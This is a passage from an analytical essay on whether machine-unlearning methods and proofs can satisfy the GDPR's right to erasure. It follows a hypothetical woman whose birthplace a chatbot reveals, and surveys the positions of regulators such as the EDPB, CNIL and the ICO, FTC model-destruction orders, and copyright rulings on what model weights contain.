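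Newer GPUs may make that compromise unnecessary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system whose protected area includes the GPUs and the links between them, and an outsider can verify the whole system. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that GPU support has made trusted hardware practical for AI, and notes that organisations can use it for training in the cloud. Trusted hardware currently looks like the most realistic way to check a full retraining run for a model the size of a chatbot.

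The verifier still has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the hardware may have flaws. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention side channels, which let an attacker learn secrets from clues such as timing. An attestation is either valid or invalid, but nobody can say how likely it is that an undiscovered flaw has made a false one look valid.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Proving that a provider ran a deletion procedure doesn't show that the procedure works. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, the method that took the least computation to prove was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted records. After gradient ascent, Hsu and colleagues' image classifier relearned its deleted images in a single pass. A provider could therefore prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had used a method that leaves the knowledge in place. Even if the provider proved that it had fully retrained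 the model, the model could still infer Berg's birthplace from her cousin's page.

A mathematical certificate can fill part of this gap, but it usually describes an ideal version of the algorithm, not the file of rounded numbers that the provider releases. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) checks that file against a standard the provider declared in advance. The work for each update grows with the square of the problem's dimension, so a dimension a thousand times larger takes a million times as much work.

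The proof of absence also doesn't rule out duplicates, because it covers only one record under one identifier. A provider could add the same data again under a fake user's name. A public log of every addition might expose this, but an honest user could have the same data, so a match would not prove cheating. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it open.

A more basic problem is that Berg never sent the provider anything. The protocol assumes that users send in their own records, so both sides have the same file. If the provider's software saved the newspaper profile without its headline, the hash of her copy would not match the hash of the provider's. A proof that her copy was absent from the training set would then be true, but it would not show that the provider's version was absent. Berg would also have to make a separate request for the forum post, which she may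 not know exists.

The proof also doesn't show which model is answering Berg's questions. The provider could unlearn one model, prove that it did, and keep using another. *ZK-APEX* (2025) addresses this by requiring every later answer or update to refer to the hash of the unlearned model, so that each one must come with a valid proof.

A proof that the deletion procedure was carried out doesn't show that the old model was destroyed. *ZK-APEX* and Eisenhofer and colleagues both treat secure erasure as a separate and difficult problem. The provider can copy a file of weights as easily as any other file, and a proof about one computer can't rule out a copy on another. Some unlearning methods also depend on keeping old material. The method that subtracts stored updates needs a record of how each example changed the weights, and *Forget Unlearning* shows that methods storing partial computations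 can leak deleted information over a series of releases.

Someone else may also have fine-tuned the old model, or trained a smaller one on its answers, and the resulting model could still place Berg in Tromsø. The provider's hashes don't cover such models, so all its proofs would remain valid. *ZK-APEX* deals with one such case, where users have personalised copies of a model. The provider publishes the change it wants, and each user's device applies the change to its own copy and proves that it did so. This works only for copies whose users take part.

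## What does the law require when it requires erasure?

The legal meaning of erasure determines whether a provider that proves it ran a deletion procedure still owes Anna Berg more, and whether it could leave her birthplace in the model without breaching its obligations. Suppose that Berg still lives in Norway, which is outside the European Union but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). Her request then falls under the same rules as one from Paris or Munich.

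### A duty without a definition

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data, to erase that data "without undue delay". The controller normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. But the regulation never defines erasure. It lists "erasure or destruction" among the things an organisation can do with data, so its drafters apparently thought of the two as different acts.

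Courts and regulators have interpreted "erasure" differently. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam papers, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took erasing a script to mean destroying it. Austria's data protection authority was more lenient in 2018, when it accepted that an insurer had erased someone's details by overwriting them with those of a made-up customer. It added that erasure didn't have to be completely irreversible, so data could count as erased even if new technology might one day make it possible to reconstruct it.

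In 2025, 32 data protection authorities asked organisations how they handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which these authorities coordinate, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Organisations often anonymise data instead of deleting it. Some only mask part of a record or replace the name with a code, which the EDPB doesn't accept as deletion. Half of the authorities that responded were also worried about backups. The EDPB concedes that editing a backup may not always be wise, but it expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, if they restore the system. An archived copy of a model's old weights raises much the same problem.

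Berg also needs one of six grounds for her request. One is withdrawing consent, which she can't do because she never gave it. Developers that train on web pages usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets an organisation use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. So her most likely route is to object, for reasons to do with her own situation. The provider must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If it can't, she can demand erasure. She could also argue that the training was unlawful from the start.

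An organisation may still refuse a person who has a valid ground for erasure if one of five exceptions applies. These include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. One data protection authority told the EDPB that organisations could lawfully refuse erasure in most of the complaints it had received.

Where the duty applies, the provider has to show that it complied, so Berg doesn't have to prove that anything is left. Article 5(2) makes controllers responsible for showing that they follow the GDPR's principles, and the EDPB recommends that they verify each erasure and be able to prove it. The maximum fine for violating people's rights under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB's example fines are far smaller. A Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000 after an appeal, partly for keeping data too long, and a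 Dutch company that ignored removal requests had to pay €6,000.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

The provider can delete its own copies of Berg's three documents like any other files. Article 17 can require it to act on the model too, but only if the weights contain personal data about her.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds that one should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the controller or anybody else. The relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the CJEU held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Data can therefore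 be anonymous in law even if identifying someone is still possible in principle.

Hamburg's data protection authority applied these ideas to language models in a discussion paper of July 2024 and concluded that the models store no personal data at all. Its argument was roughly this:

1. A language model breaks text into tokens, so a name usually enters it as several fragments.
2. Training turns the fragments into numbers that describe how they relate to one another. No single number or fragment refers to a person.
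3. Identifiers that the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, do point to particular people.
4. A model can sometimes reproduce personal data from its training set, but this doesn't prove that the data is stored in it, and extracting the data may take disproportionate effort.

On this view, Berg has no right to make the provider change the model's weights. She could still make demands about the chatbot's output, because a sentence giving her birthplace is personal data whatever produced it. The authority also concluded that using a model could be lawful even if training it had broken the law.

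The argument about fragments would also imply that compressing a customer database makes it anonymous, since the compressed file contains no readable names, and nobody would say that. The comparison is imperfect, because decompression recovers every record exactly, while a language model reproduces only some of its training data, mixed with guesses. It seems more sensible to judge each model by what someone can extract from it than to rule on all models at once.

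The EDPB took this approach five months later. Ireland's authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data should always count as anonymous, and the EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Even if a developer never meant a model to reveal personal data, information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that only a machine can read it. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The opinion doesn't overrule Hamburg's paper, but national authorities are supposed to take the "utmost account" of the opinion.

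For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they were trying to.

The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning anyone whose data went into the model. A model trained on documents about 50 million people therefore isn't anonymous if it would reveal the private details of 200 of them, even though they make up only 0.0004% of the total.

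A developer can't call a model anonymous if it was trained to imitate one person's voice or to answer questions about particular people using the training data. For other models, anonymity depends on the circumstances. The EDPB distinguishes an internal model that only employees can use from one that is open to the public, where neither the number of people nor their methods are known. A chatbot's provider can lower the risk that queries reveal personal data by controlling the outputs, but the EDPB notes that this may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. The assessment must also consider direct access to the model. An output filter is therefore a weak argument for anonymity when anyone can download the model's weights.

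According to the opinion, withstanding a range of well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. Authorities should also look at how the developer chose its data, whether it used privacy-preserving training, and what its documentation shows. If the documentation doesn't convince an authority that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, the authority may conclude that the developer has breached Article 5(2), even if it hasn't extracted anyone's data from the model.

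If the chatbot names Tromsø as Berg's birthplace because it trained on her three documents, the weights probably contain personal data about her. If the provider retrains without those documents and the new model infers her birthplace from a page about her cousin, she may still have a claim. That page mentions the hospital where Berg was born, so it also contains personal data about her. The EDPB also counts a model's statistical inferences, accurate or not, among the data that can be extracted. The GDPR therefore covers more than the record claim about the three documents, and removing them may not be enough.

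However, the EDPB considers that if the provider makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data that users typed in. This gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, which helps explain why the EDPB wants authorities to examine such claims thoroughly.

A company that runs somebody else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer lawfully obtained and used any personal data the model contains. How detailed the assessment must be depends on the risks of the company's own use. Berg could ask about it if she complained to a company that had never seen the training documents, but it wouldn't help the company find her data in the weights.

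### When is a filter enough?

If a model contains personal data and Berg has a valid claim, Article 17 is most naturally read as requiring the controller to erase the data. Article 17(1) makes no exception for expensive deletion. Cost appears only in Article 17(2), which requires a controller that has made the data public to take "reasonable steps", considering the technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the request. Under Article 19, the controller must also notify those to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

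France's authority, CNIL, nevertheless treats proportionality as part of the answer for models. Its guidance of February 2025 on people's rights in AI development suggests something like the following sequence:

1. If the developer still has the training data, look for the person there, then check whether the model has memorised what it contains.
2. Retrain the model without the data if this is proportionate. The developer can retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once.
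3. If retraining would be disproportionate, use other measures, such as filters that stop the model from outputting the data.
4. Show that the filters work. CNIL prefers general rules that stop a model from giving out certain kinds of personal data to a blacklist of the people who have complained.

CNIL also accepts that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request. It expects this to change as the research improves, so a developer that could reasonably say in 2025 that a filter was the best option available might not be able to say so later.

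CNIL's approach has a decent legal argument behind it. Under Recital 4 of the GDPR, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights in line with the principle of proportionality. Spending $100 million to retrain a model so that it loses one birthplace would be hard to defend on that basis. The counterargument is that the drafters put an exception for disproportionate effort in Article 19 but not in Article 17(1), which suggests they left it out deliberately. It is also somewhat awkward that a developer's own design choices can make compliance disproportionate. A developer that trained a single enormous network could argue that erasure costs too much, even though with SISA it would have had to retrain only a few sub-models.

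Filters can also block too much. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name only by blocking all information about them. If the provider did this for Berg, the chatbot would stop naming Tromsø, but it would also stop answering questions about her races. That may be worth it for a private person, but for a politician it would restrict what the public can learn.

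The CJEU has already accepted a form of suppression for search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), it held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of a search for their name. CNIL later fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links from its sites worldwide. In the resulting case, *Google v CNIL* (2019), the court ruled that EU law required removal only from the versions of the search engine for member states. People in the EU could still reach the links through another version, so the court also required measures to prevent this or "at the very least, seriously discourage" it.

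This is probably a provider's best support for answering an erasure request with a filter. The court was interpreting Article 17, among other provisions, and didn't require that access become impossible. The newspaper's page stayed online, and Google could still show it in searches for anything other than the person's name. A provider could argue that a filter on questions about Berg does the same thing.

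But the ruling was about the geographical reach of a duty to remove links, so it doesn't settle what a developer must do with its own weights. A search engine links to a page that someone else published, perhaps lawfully, while a chatbot composes the sentence itself, so there is no other publisher who could take it down. "Seriously discourage" might describe a filter on a hosted chatbot fairly well, but the comparison fails if the provider publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

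The EDPB's opinion on models also mentions that a developer could let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the developer can try unlearning techniques. Berg could send in the question that produced "Tromsø". The EDPB lists this among safeguards that go beyond a developer's legal obligations, so it can't replace a proper response under Article 17.

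### Regulators in 2026

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator across the EEA. If Berg complained in Norway about one of these companies, the Irish regulator would probably lead the investigation. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Much of this supervision is voluntary. Companies discuss a product with the regulator before launching it, and the regulator recommends changes. The report's observations on AI have separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on erasure. This emphasis makes sense for a regulator that gets involved before launch, when a company can still leave someone's data out, but it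 is less useful to a person whose data went into a model two years ago.

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been more open about the difficulty. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had selected eleven developers based on the risk of violations, British market share and use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

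The commitments include clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are mostly about documents. Anthropic updated the privacy policy that covers people who don't use its products, and Apple promised to describe its safety measures and the filters that exclude data from training. These changes could help Berg find out whether a developer had used her data and where to send a request, but not what the developer would do to the model afterwards.

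The ICO acknowledges, in a statement quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, that current training methods make it technically hard for developers to comply with British data protection law, and it is raising the issue with the government. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the regulator also accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an open problem. Yet *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists four things the ICO still requires of developers: to enable people to exercise their rights, to identify a lawful basis for training, to be transparent, and to show that safeguards materially reduce the risk. Materially reducing a risk is a much softer standard than erasure. The ICO describes its approach as pragmatic and proportionate, which suggests that it won't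 punish a developer for failing to do what nobody can yet do.

A developer might instead reply that it can't find Berg in the model. Article 11 of the GDPR, which British law retains, relieves a controller of some duties if it can't identify the person making the request. According to SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI*, a summary by a British society for technology law, the ICO said in 2024 that developers relying on Article 11 must demonstrate that they can't identify people and must let people supply more information that would identify them. Berg could supply her full name, the three web addresses and a prompt that makes the chatbot name her birthplace. It would then be hard for the developer to maintain that it can't find her.

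In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law that includes two relevant changes to the GDPR. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation could. The Commission presented this as following the CJEU's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which held that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for everyone. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which they thought went well beyond the ruling. The new definition might not make much difference to Berg, because a chatbot that connects "Anna Berg" with "Tromsø" already identifies her by name.

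The other change concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Suppose the family-history post mentions that Berg's grandparents were Sámi. Under the proposal, a developer that found such data in a training set or a model would have to remove it. If removal required disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the data from being used in outputs or reaching third parties. This would make CNIL's fallback law, at least for sensitive data. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

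The EDPB has moved in a similar direction under the existing law. In its draft guidelines on collecting web pages for generative AI, which Jameson describes in *Mind the gap*, it accepts that a developer can't always know beforehand whether it will pick up sensitive data. The strict ban on using such data might then not apply, provided that the developer didn't collect the data intentionally, couldn't easily have known it was there, acts to prevent its spread, and works in a way that resembles a search engine. Jameson finds that British and EU expectations broadly agree, except on sensitive data and documentation.

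### Deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 17, but the California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents a right to have businesses delete their personal information. The Act also answers the question that Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed about. An amendment known as AB 1008, in effect since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. The test is what the system can output, so it doesn't matter that the weights look like meaningless numbers.

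Even so, the right is narrower than Berg's. It covers information a business collected from the person making the request, and the statute excludes much publicly available information. If Berg moved to San Francisco, she could ask a chatbot's provider to delete what she had typed into it, but probably not the three documents other people had written and published. AB 1008 may make a model subject to the statute without giving her a claim over what the model learned from the web.

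California's regulations define deletion more specifically than the GDPR does. A business can permanently and completely erase the information from its existing systems, other than archives and backups. Alternatively, it can deidentify the information or combine it with other people's. Information is deidentified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer something about a particular person and the business promises not to try. Whether a business has complied can therefore depend on a judgement about what is reasonable.

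The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken the most drastic approach. It has ordered several companies to destroy their models:

| Company | Year | What the company had done | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | The photos, and face-recognition models built with users' data |
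| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collected data from children without proper parental consent | The data, and any models built with it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | The images, and models built with them |

The Everalbum order required the company to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data concerned. Nobody had to show that the model remembered a particular face, or that an attacker could extract one. The company had 90 days to comply and had to confirm the destruction in a statement under penalty of perjury.

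An order like this is about as close to a binary rule as erasure law gets. It requires the files to be deleted, so it avoids the difficulties of approximate unlearning. The evidence of deletion is still only someone's word, backed by the threat of prosecution. The order is also a penalty for breaking the law, not a right that one person can exercise. Ordering a company to destroy a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because of one birthplace would be absurd. European authorities have a comparable power, and the EDPB mentions erasing a whole model as a possible remedy for unlawful training, but only after the authority has considered whether a smaller step would do and whether the measure is proportionate.

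### Do the weights hold a copy?

Courts in copyright cases have faced a similar question about what a model contains. Two rulings issued a week apart in November 2025 appear to give opposite answers.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, but still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the model didn't store the photographs and never had. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

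In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Regional Court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court said it didn't matter that the model represented the lyrics as probabilities, because people could still perceive them with the help of a machine. It ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis, didn't cover memorised lyrics. The judgment was not final when issued.

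The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the two courts had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model reproduced almost in full, while the London court accepted that the model in its case held no copies. Both would probably agree that a model doesn't contain a work merely because training on it changed the weights. They differ in principle on what counts as storing a work. For the Munich court, reliable reproduction was enough, whatever form the stored information took. The London court's reasoning leaves less room for this view, and the appeal may clarify how much room.

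Neither ruling decides anything about Berg's birthplace. Copyright protects a text's expression, not the facts in it, so the newspaper might object to a copy of its profile but not to the word "Tromsø". The Munich court's inference wouldn't transfer well either, because a model can't plausibly reproduce a whole song by luck but could easily guess a Norwegian city. Still, the Munich judgment makes Hamburg's argument look weaker, because a German court has now held that a model can contain a text even when the text has been broken into numbers.

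### How Berg's complaint becomes a yes or no

Grasshoff and colleagues argued that data protection law implicitly assumes a binary guarantee, and the outcome of a case is indeed binary. If Berg complains, the authority will eventually decide whether the provider has breached Article 17. It must first answer several other yes-or-no questions, but the wording of the law makes most of them matters of degree.

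| Question for the authority | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|
| Can the provider override her objection? | Whether its reasons are "compelling" enough |
| Does freedom of expression protect the data? | How much the public's interest weighs against her privacy |
| Do the weights contain personal data about her? | Whether the likelihood of obtaining it is "insignificant", by means "reasonably likely" to be used |
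| Must the provider retrain? | Whether the cost is proportionate, if the authority follows CNIL |
| Did the provider act in time? | What counts as "undue delay" |

Somebody has to turn a quantity into a verdict, as the auditor did with the 2% threshold for the word "Tromsø". But the auditor chose the threshold beforehand and could calculate how often it would give the wrong verdict. No authority has published a figure for "insignificant", and two reasonable authorities could disagree about the same model. The weighing of interests may not be measurable at all. Revealing a birthplace is harmless for most people, but it could matter a great deal to someone hiding from a violent relative, and the law allows for that difference.

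The sanction is also a matter of degree. An authority that finds a breach can issue a reprimand, order the provider to comply or impose a fine, and it has to consider how serious the breach was and what the provider did to limit the damage. A provider that retrained but overlooked the forum post and one that threw the request away might both be in breach, but the second would likely face a heavier sanction.

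A finding that a model contains no personal data can also stop being true. Under Recital 26, authorities should consider both the technology available when the data is in use and how technology is developing. Suppose an authority decides in 2026 that nobody could reasonably extract Berg's birthplace from a model, and two years later someone publishes an inexpensive way to do it. The model would then contain personal data, even though its weights had not changed. If the provider had let people download the model in the meantime, it could not recall the copies.

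## Where does statistical assurance fall short of legal erasure?

Suppose the provider accepts Anna Berg's objection. She has sent it the three web addresses and the question that made the chatbot answer "Tromsø". The provider deletes its copies of the three documents, runs an unlearning method on the model, tests the result and writes back to her. She wants to read "We have erased your birthplace from the model", but no test or proof available in late 2026 would justify that sentence for an ordinary chatbot. What the provider could truthfully sign depends on its evidence (the figures are only examples):

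| Evidence | What the provider could truthfully sign | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical certificate | "Our method produces models within ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 of models retrained without these three documents, if the proof's assumptions hold." | Do these documents still affect the model? |
| Membership audit | "Our test detects the documents in 70% of models trained on them, and raises a false alarm for 5% of other models. It did not detect them in ours." | Is there evidence that the provider ignored the request? |
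| Sampling bound | "We asked 'Where was Anna Berg born?' 1,024 times at our usual settings. No answer contained 'Tromsø', so we are 99% confident that the rate is below 0.45%." | Can users obtain the data through ordinary questions? |
| Internal inspection | "We searched the weights with a method that finds 90% of the facts we hide in test models. It found no trace of the birthplace." | Can someone who has the weights extract the data? |
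| Proof of procedure | "We ran this retraining program on our training data without these three files, and it produced the model with this fingerprint." | What did the provider do about the request? |

The first row is hypothetical for now, because nobody seems to have produced such a certificate for a chatbot-sized model after ordinary training. The last row is realistic mainly for a provider that was going to retrain anyway. Its sentence is the most certain of the five but doesn't mention her birthplace, whereas the sampling bound does, though only for one wording of one question.

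A provider with several kinds of evidence can't simply multiply their error rates, because different tests can miss the same fact for the same reason. A fact hidden well enough to escape the inspection may also be one that ordinary questions fail to bring out.

### One person or an average

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted in July 2026, treat a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A re-identification technique counts as successful even if it works against only one person. Most measures of unlearning are averages over many records or many runs, so a method can score very well even if it failed for Berg. Grasshoff and colleagues similarly note that privacy audits may measure a model's overall tendency to leak without showing whether one person's request was met.

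In another respect the draft is more lenient than many tests. In one of its examples, someone infers salaries from staff data and gets one employee's salary right, but can't tell whose. The EDPB doesn't count this inference as effective, because the person can't be confident enough in any one answer to treat that employee differently. By the same reasoning, a stranger who asks about Berg many times and gets Oslo far more often than Tromsø may not have obtained her birthplace in a legally relevant sense, though a test that scores the worst of 128 answers would record a leak. The stranger is in a better position if they can check the candidates against a public register or an old race result.

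### Data about Berg or documents on a list

Certificates and proofs of procedure cover only the records in the forget set, but the GDPR covers any information relating to Berg, so the provider needs a way to decide whether something in the model relates to her. For cases in which nobody can trace how an inference came about, the EDPB's draft suggests producing the supposedly anonymous data twice, once from the full original dataset and once from a copy without the person's records. If an inference about the person works only with the first version, it relies on their records, and the data relates to them.

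This is very close to the retrained reference, but in the EDPB's version the forget set is all data relating to the person. For Berg, that would include the cousin's page that mentions the hospital where she was born, and any undiscovered copies of the forum post. A certificate for three listed documents therefore covers less data than the legal test does.

The same test limits what Berg can demand. In the draft's example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but it came from general knowledge about the population, so the statement itself isn't. A model retrained without anything about Berg might likewise guess Tromsø because many members of northern running clubs come from there. The chatbot's answer would still be personal data about her, but it wouldn't show that the weights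 contained personal data about her. An auditor who counts every "Tromsø" as a failure may therefore find a legal problem where there is none.

The EDPB says that these guidelines don't interpret provisions that require erasure, so applying them to Article 17 takes an extra step. CNIL supplies that step in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), where it says that people can exercise their rights against a model only if the model isn't anonymous. The anonymity test therefore determines whether the weights contain anything that Berg can ask to have erased.

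### Who has to show what

The provider has to demonstrate compliance, but most tests are better at demonstrating failure. The audit in the table, for example, would pass 30% of models trained on the documents.

When a developer can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has memorised someone's data, CNIL recommends telling the person that memorisation is possible. That disclosure would be honest, but it would hardly show that the developer had erased anything.

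The GDPR also limits how hard the provider must look. Under Article 11, a controller need not collect or process additional information just to identify someone. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that a privacy audit may count as such processing, particularly for a company that never had the training data. They add that any attack on a model risks exposing other people. But they warn that reading this argument broadly would create a dangerous loophole, since almost any provider could say it was unable to find Berg in its weights.

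### How long an assurance lasts

The five sentences in the table remain true for different lengths of time. The proof of procedure can't expire, because it describes a past event. The certificate still holds after fine-tuning as long as the new data contains nothing from the forget set. But the sampling bound no longer holds once the provider changes the weights, the sampling settings or the instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. It also gives little information about what people can do with published weights.

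An inspection can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because extraction methods improve. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster, and it recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. A careful provider would therefore date its letter to Berg and say when it will test again.

Other companies may meanwhile have built on the old weights. Grasshoff and colleagues call such derivatives "models in the dark" when nobody can properly trace them. Each one can give another company Berg's data, and companies in these supply chains typically know little about anyone more than one step away. CNIL suggests that developers could require customers by contract to use only a regularly updated version. This would help with known customers but do little about a derivative of a derivative.

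### Has a regulator named a number?

Neither the EDPB nor CNIL appears to have named an acceptable ε, leak rate or detection rate. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation keeps the word "insignificant" without giving a figure. CNIL expects developers that rely on output filters to show that the filters are "sufficiently effective and robust", which it explains as people being unable to circumvent them. Taken literally, this is a binary standard that no chatbot filter could be shown to meet, though CNIL presumably has something more practical in mind.

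In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) currently expects developers to use output filters when they have unintentionally collected sensitive data. It says unlearning algorithms may become an alternative to filters or retraining if they can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". The wording suggests that the EDPB doesn't think they can do so yet, and it leaves open whether an (ε, δ) certificate would count as a guarantee. Both drafts were open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Iceland's Data Protection Authority, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*), so the final versions may be more specific.

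Work on a test protocol has progressed further. Xue and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on verification lacked a unified framework, and Grasshoff and colleagues still found no standard mechanism a year later. In *PANAME* (2025), CNIL announced a project with France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit for digital regulation and a research programme led by the computer science institute Inria to build a common set of privacy tests for AI models. The partners published the first version on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026).

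PANAME covers five steps, from connecting to a model to producing a report, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. It can run membership inference and try to reconstruct training data, with or without access to a model's internals. About thirty companies tried it before its release. The four partners stress that a clean result doesn't rule out leaks.

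PANAME is probably the nearest thing to an official protocol, but it is meant to help decide whether the GDPR applies to a model, not to check whether one person's data has been deleted. In its 2026 call for volunteers, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)*, CNIL asked companies whether they could supply comparison models, which some of the tests need. For a large chatbot, that could be the most expensive part. CNIL also told participants to make sure that no decision about an individual was based on the results. That safeguard was for a research trial, so it doesn't prevent later use in complaints. A shared procedure makes results comparable, but somebody still has to decide which results are good enough.

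Regulators would find it hard to set a single numerical limit for erasure. A limit on ε would set how closely the model must resemble a retrained one, but the retrained model might reveal the birthplace too. A limit on the leak rate would mean little unless the regulator also fixed the questions, the sampling settings and the method of detecting leaks. CNIL also weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the developer, so one limit would not suit every request. Regulators would probably find it easier to agree on how to test and which error rates to report, and then judge each request individually.

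### Only retraining or destruction will do

Without an agreed threshold, people can defend different views of what erasure requires. The strictest is that the provider must retrain the model or destroy it. Grasshoff and colleagues quote Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that full retraining is the only current unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that Article 17 therefore gives people a legal basis to request it. The strongest argument for this view is that Article 17(1) has no exception for costly deletion. The strict view also gives developers a reason to design models that they can afford to retrain. The US Federal Trade Commission has used similar reasoning in ordering companies to destroy models, though it did so as a penalty.

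The premise is slightly too strong. SISA is exact even though it retrains only part of a system, and some approximate methods come with proofs. But the premise is about right for a chatbot that has already gone through ordinary training.

The main objection to requiring retraining is that it can be disproportionate. CNIL says a developer may in principle refuse when a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that uses many public sources, because retraining would be very expensive. But if an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim, CNIL says the developer must in principle offer a solution. Retraining can also fail to erase someone's data if the provider overlooks a forum post that contains it.

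Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that even if approximate unlearning makes a model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one, leftover patterns may continue to shape what it says about a person, who then loses control over how others see them. But if the two models are indistinguishable, the retrained one must have much the same patterns, so the argument applies as much to retraining as to approximate unlearning.

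### A small risk is enough

The law already tolerates a small risk for anonymous data, and Austria's data protection authority and California's regulations leave some room for it in deletion too. For AI models, one can also argue that if the likelihood of obtaining anyone's data from a model is insignificant, the model is anonymous and contains no personal data to erase. On this view, demanding certainty from Berg's provider would hold it to a stricter standard than the GDPR uses to define personal data.

 

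The main objection is that nobody can currently show the likelihood is that low. A bound would have to hold for every person in the training data and for every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct extraction from the weights. Depending on the circumstances, the EDPB says, this may include means available to rogue employees, investigative journalists and cybercriminals. Asking a model a sample of ordinary questions gives little evidence about what these people could extract, even if none of the answers reveals personal data.

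### An audited procedure is all anyone can ask

Thudi and colleagues hold that only claims about the unlearning procedure can be audited. The best argument for this view is an analogy with ordinary record-keeping. A clinic that shreds a patient's file can show when and how it did so, and nobody expects it to prove that no copy exists anywhere. If the law requires providers to demonstrate compliance, it seems fair to ask them to show that they followed the procedure, since that is the only thing they can demonstrate with a yes or no.

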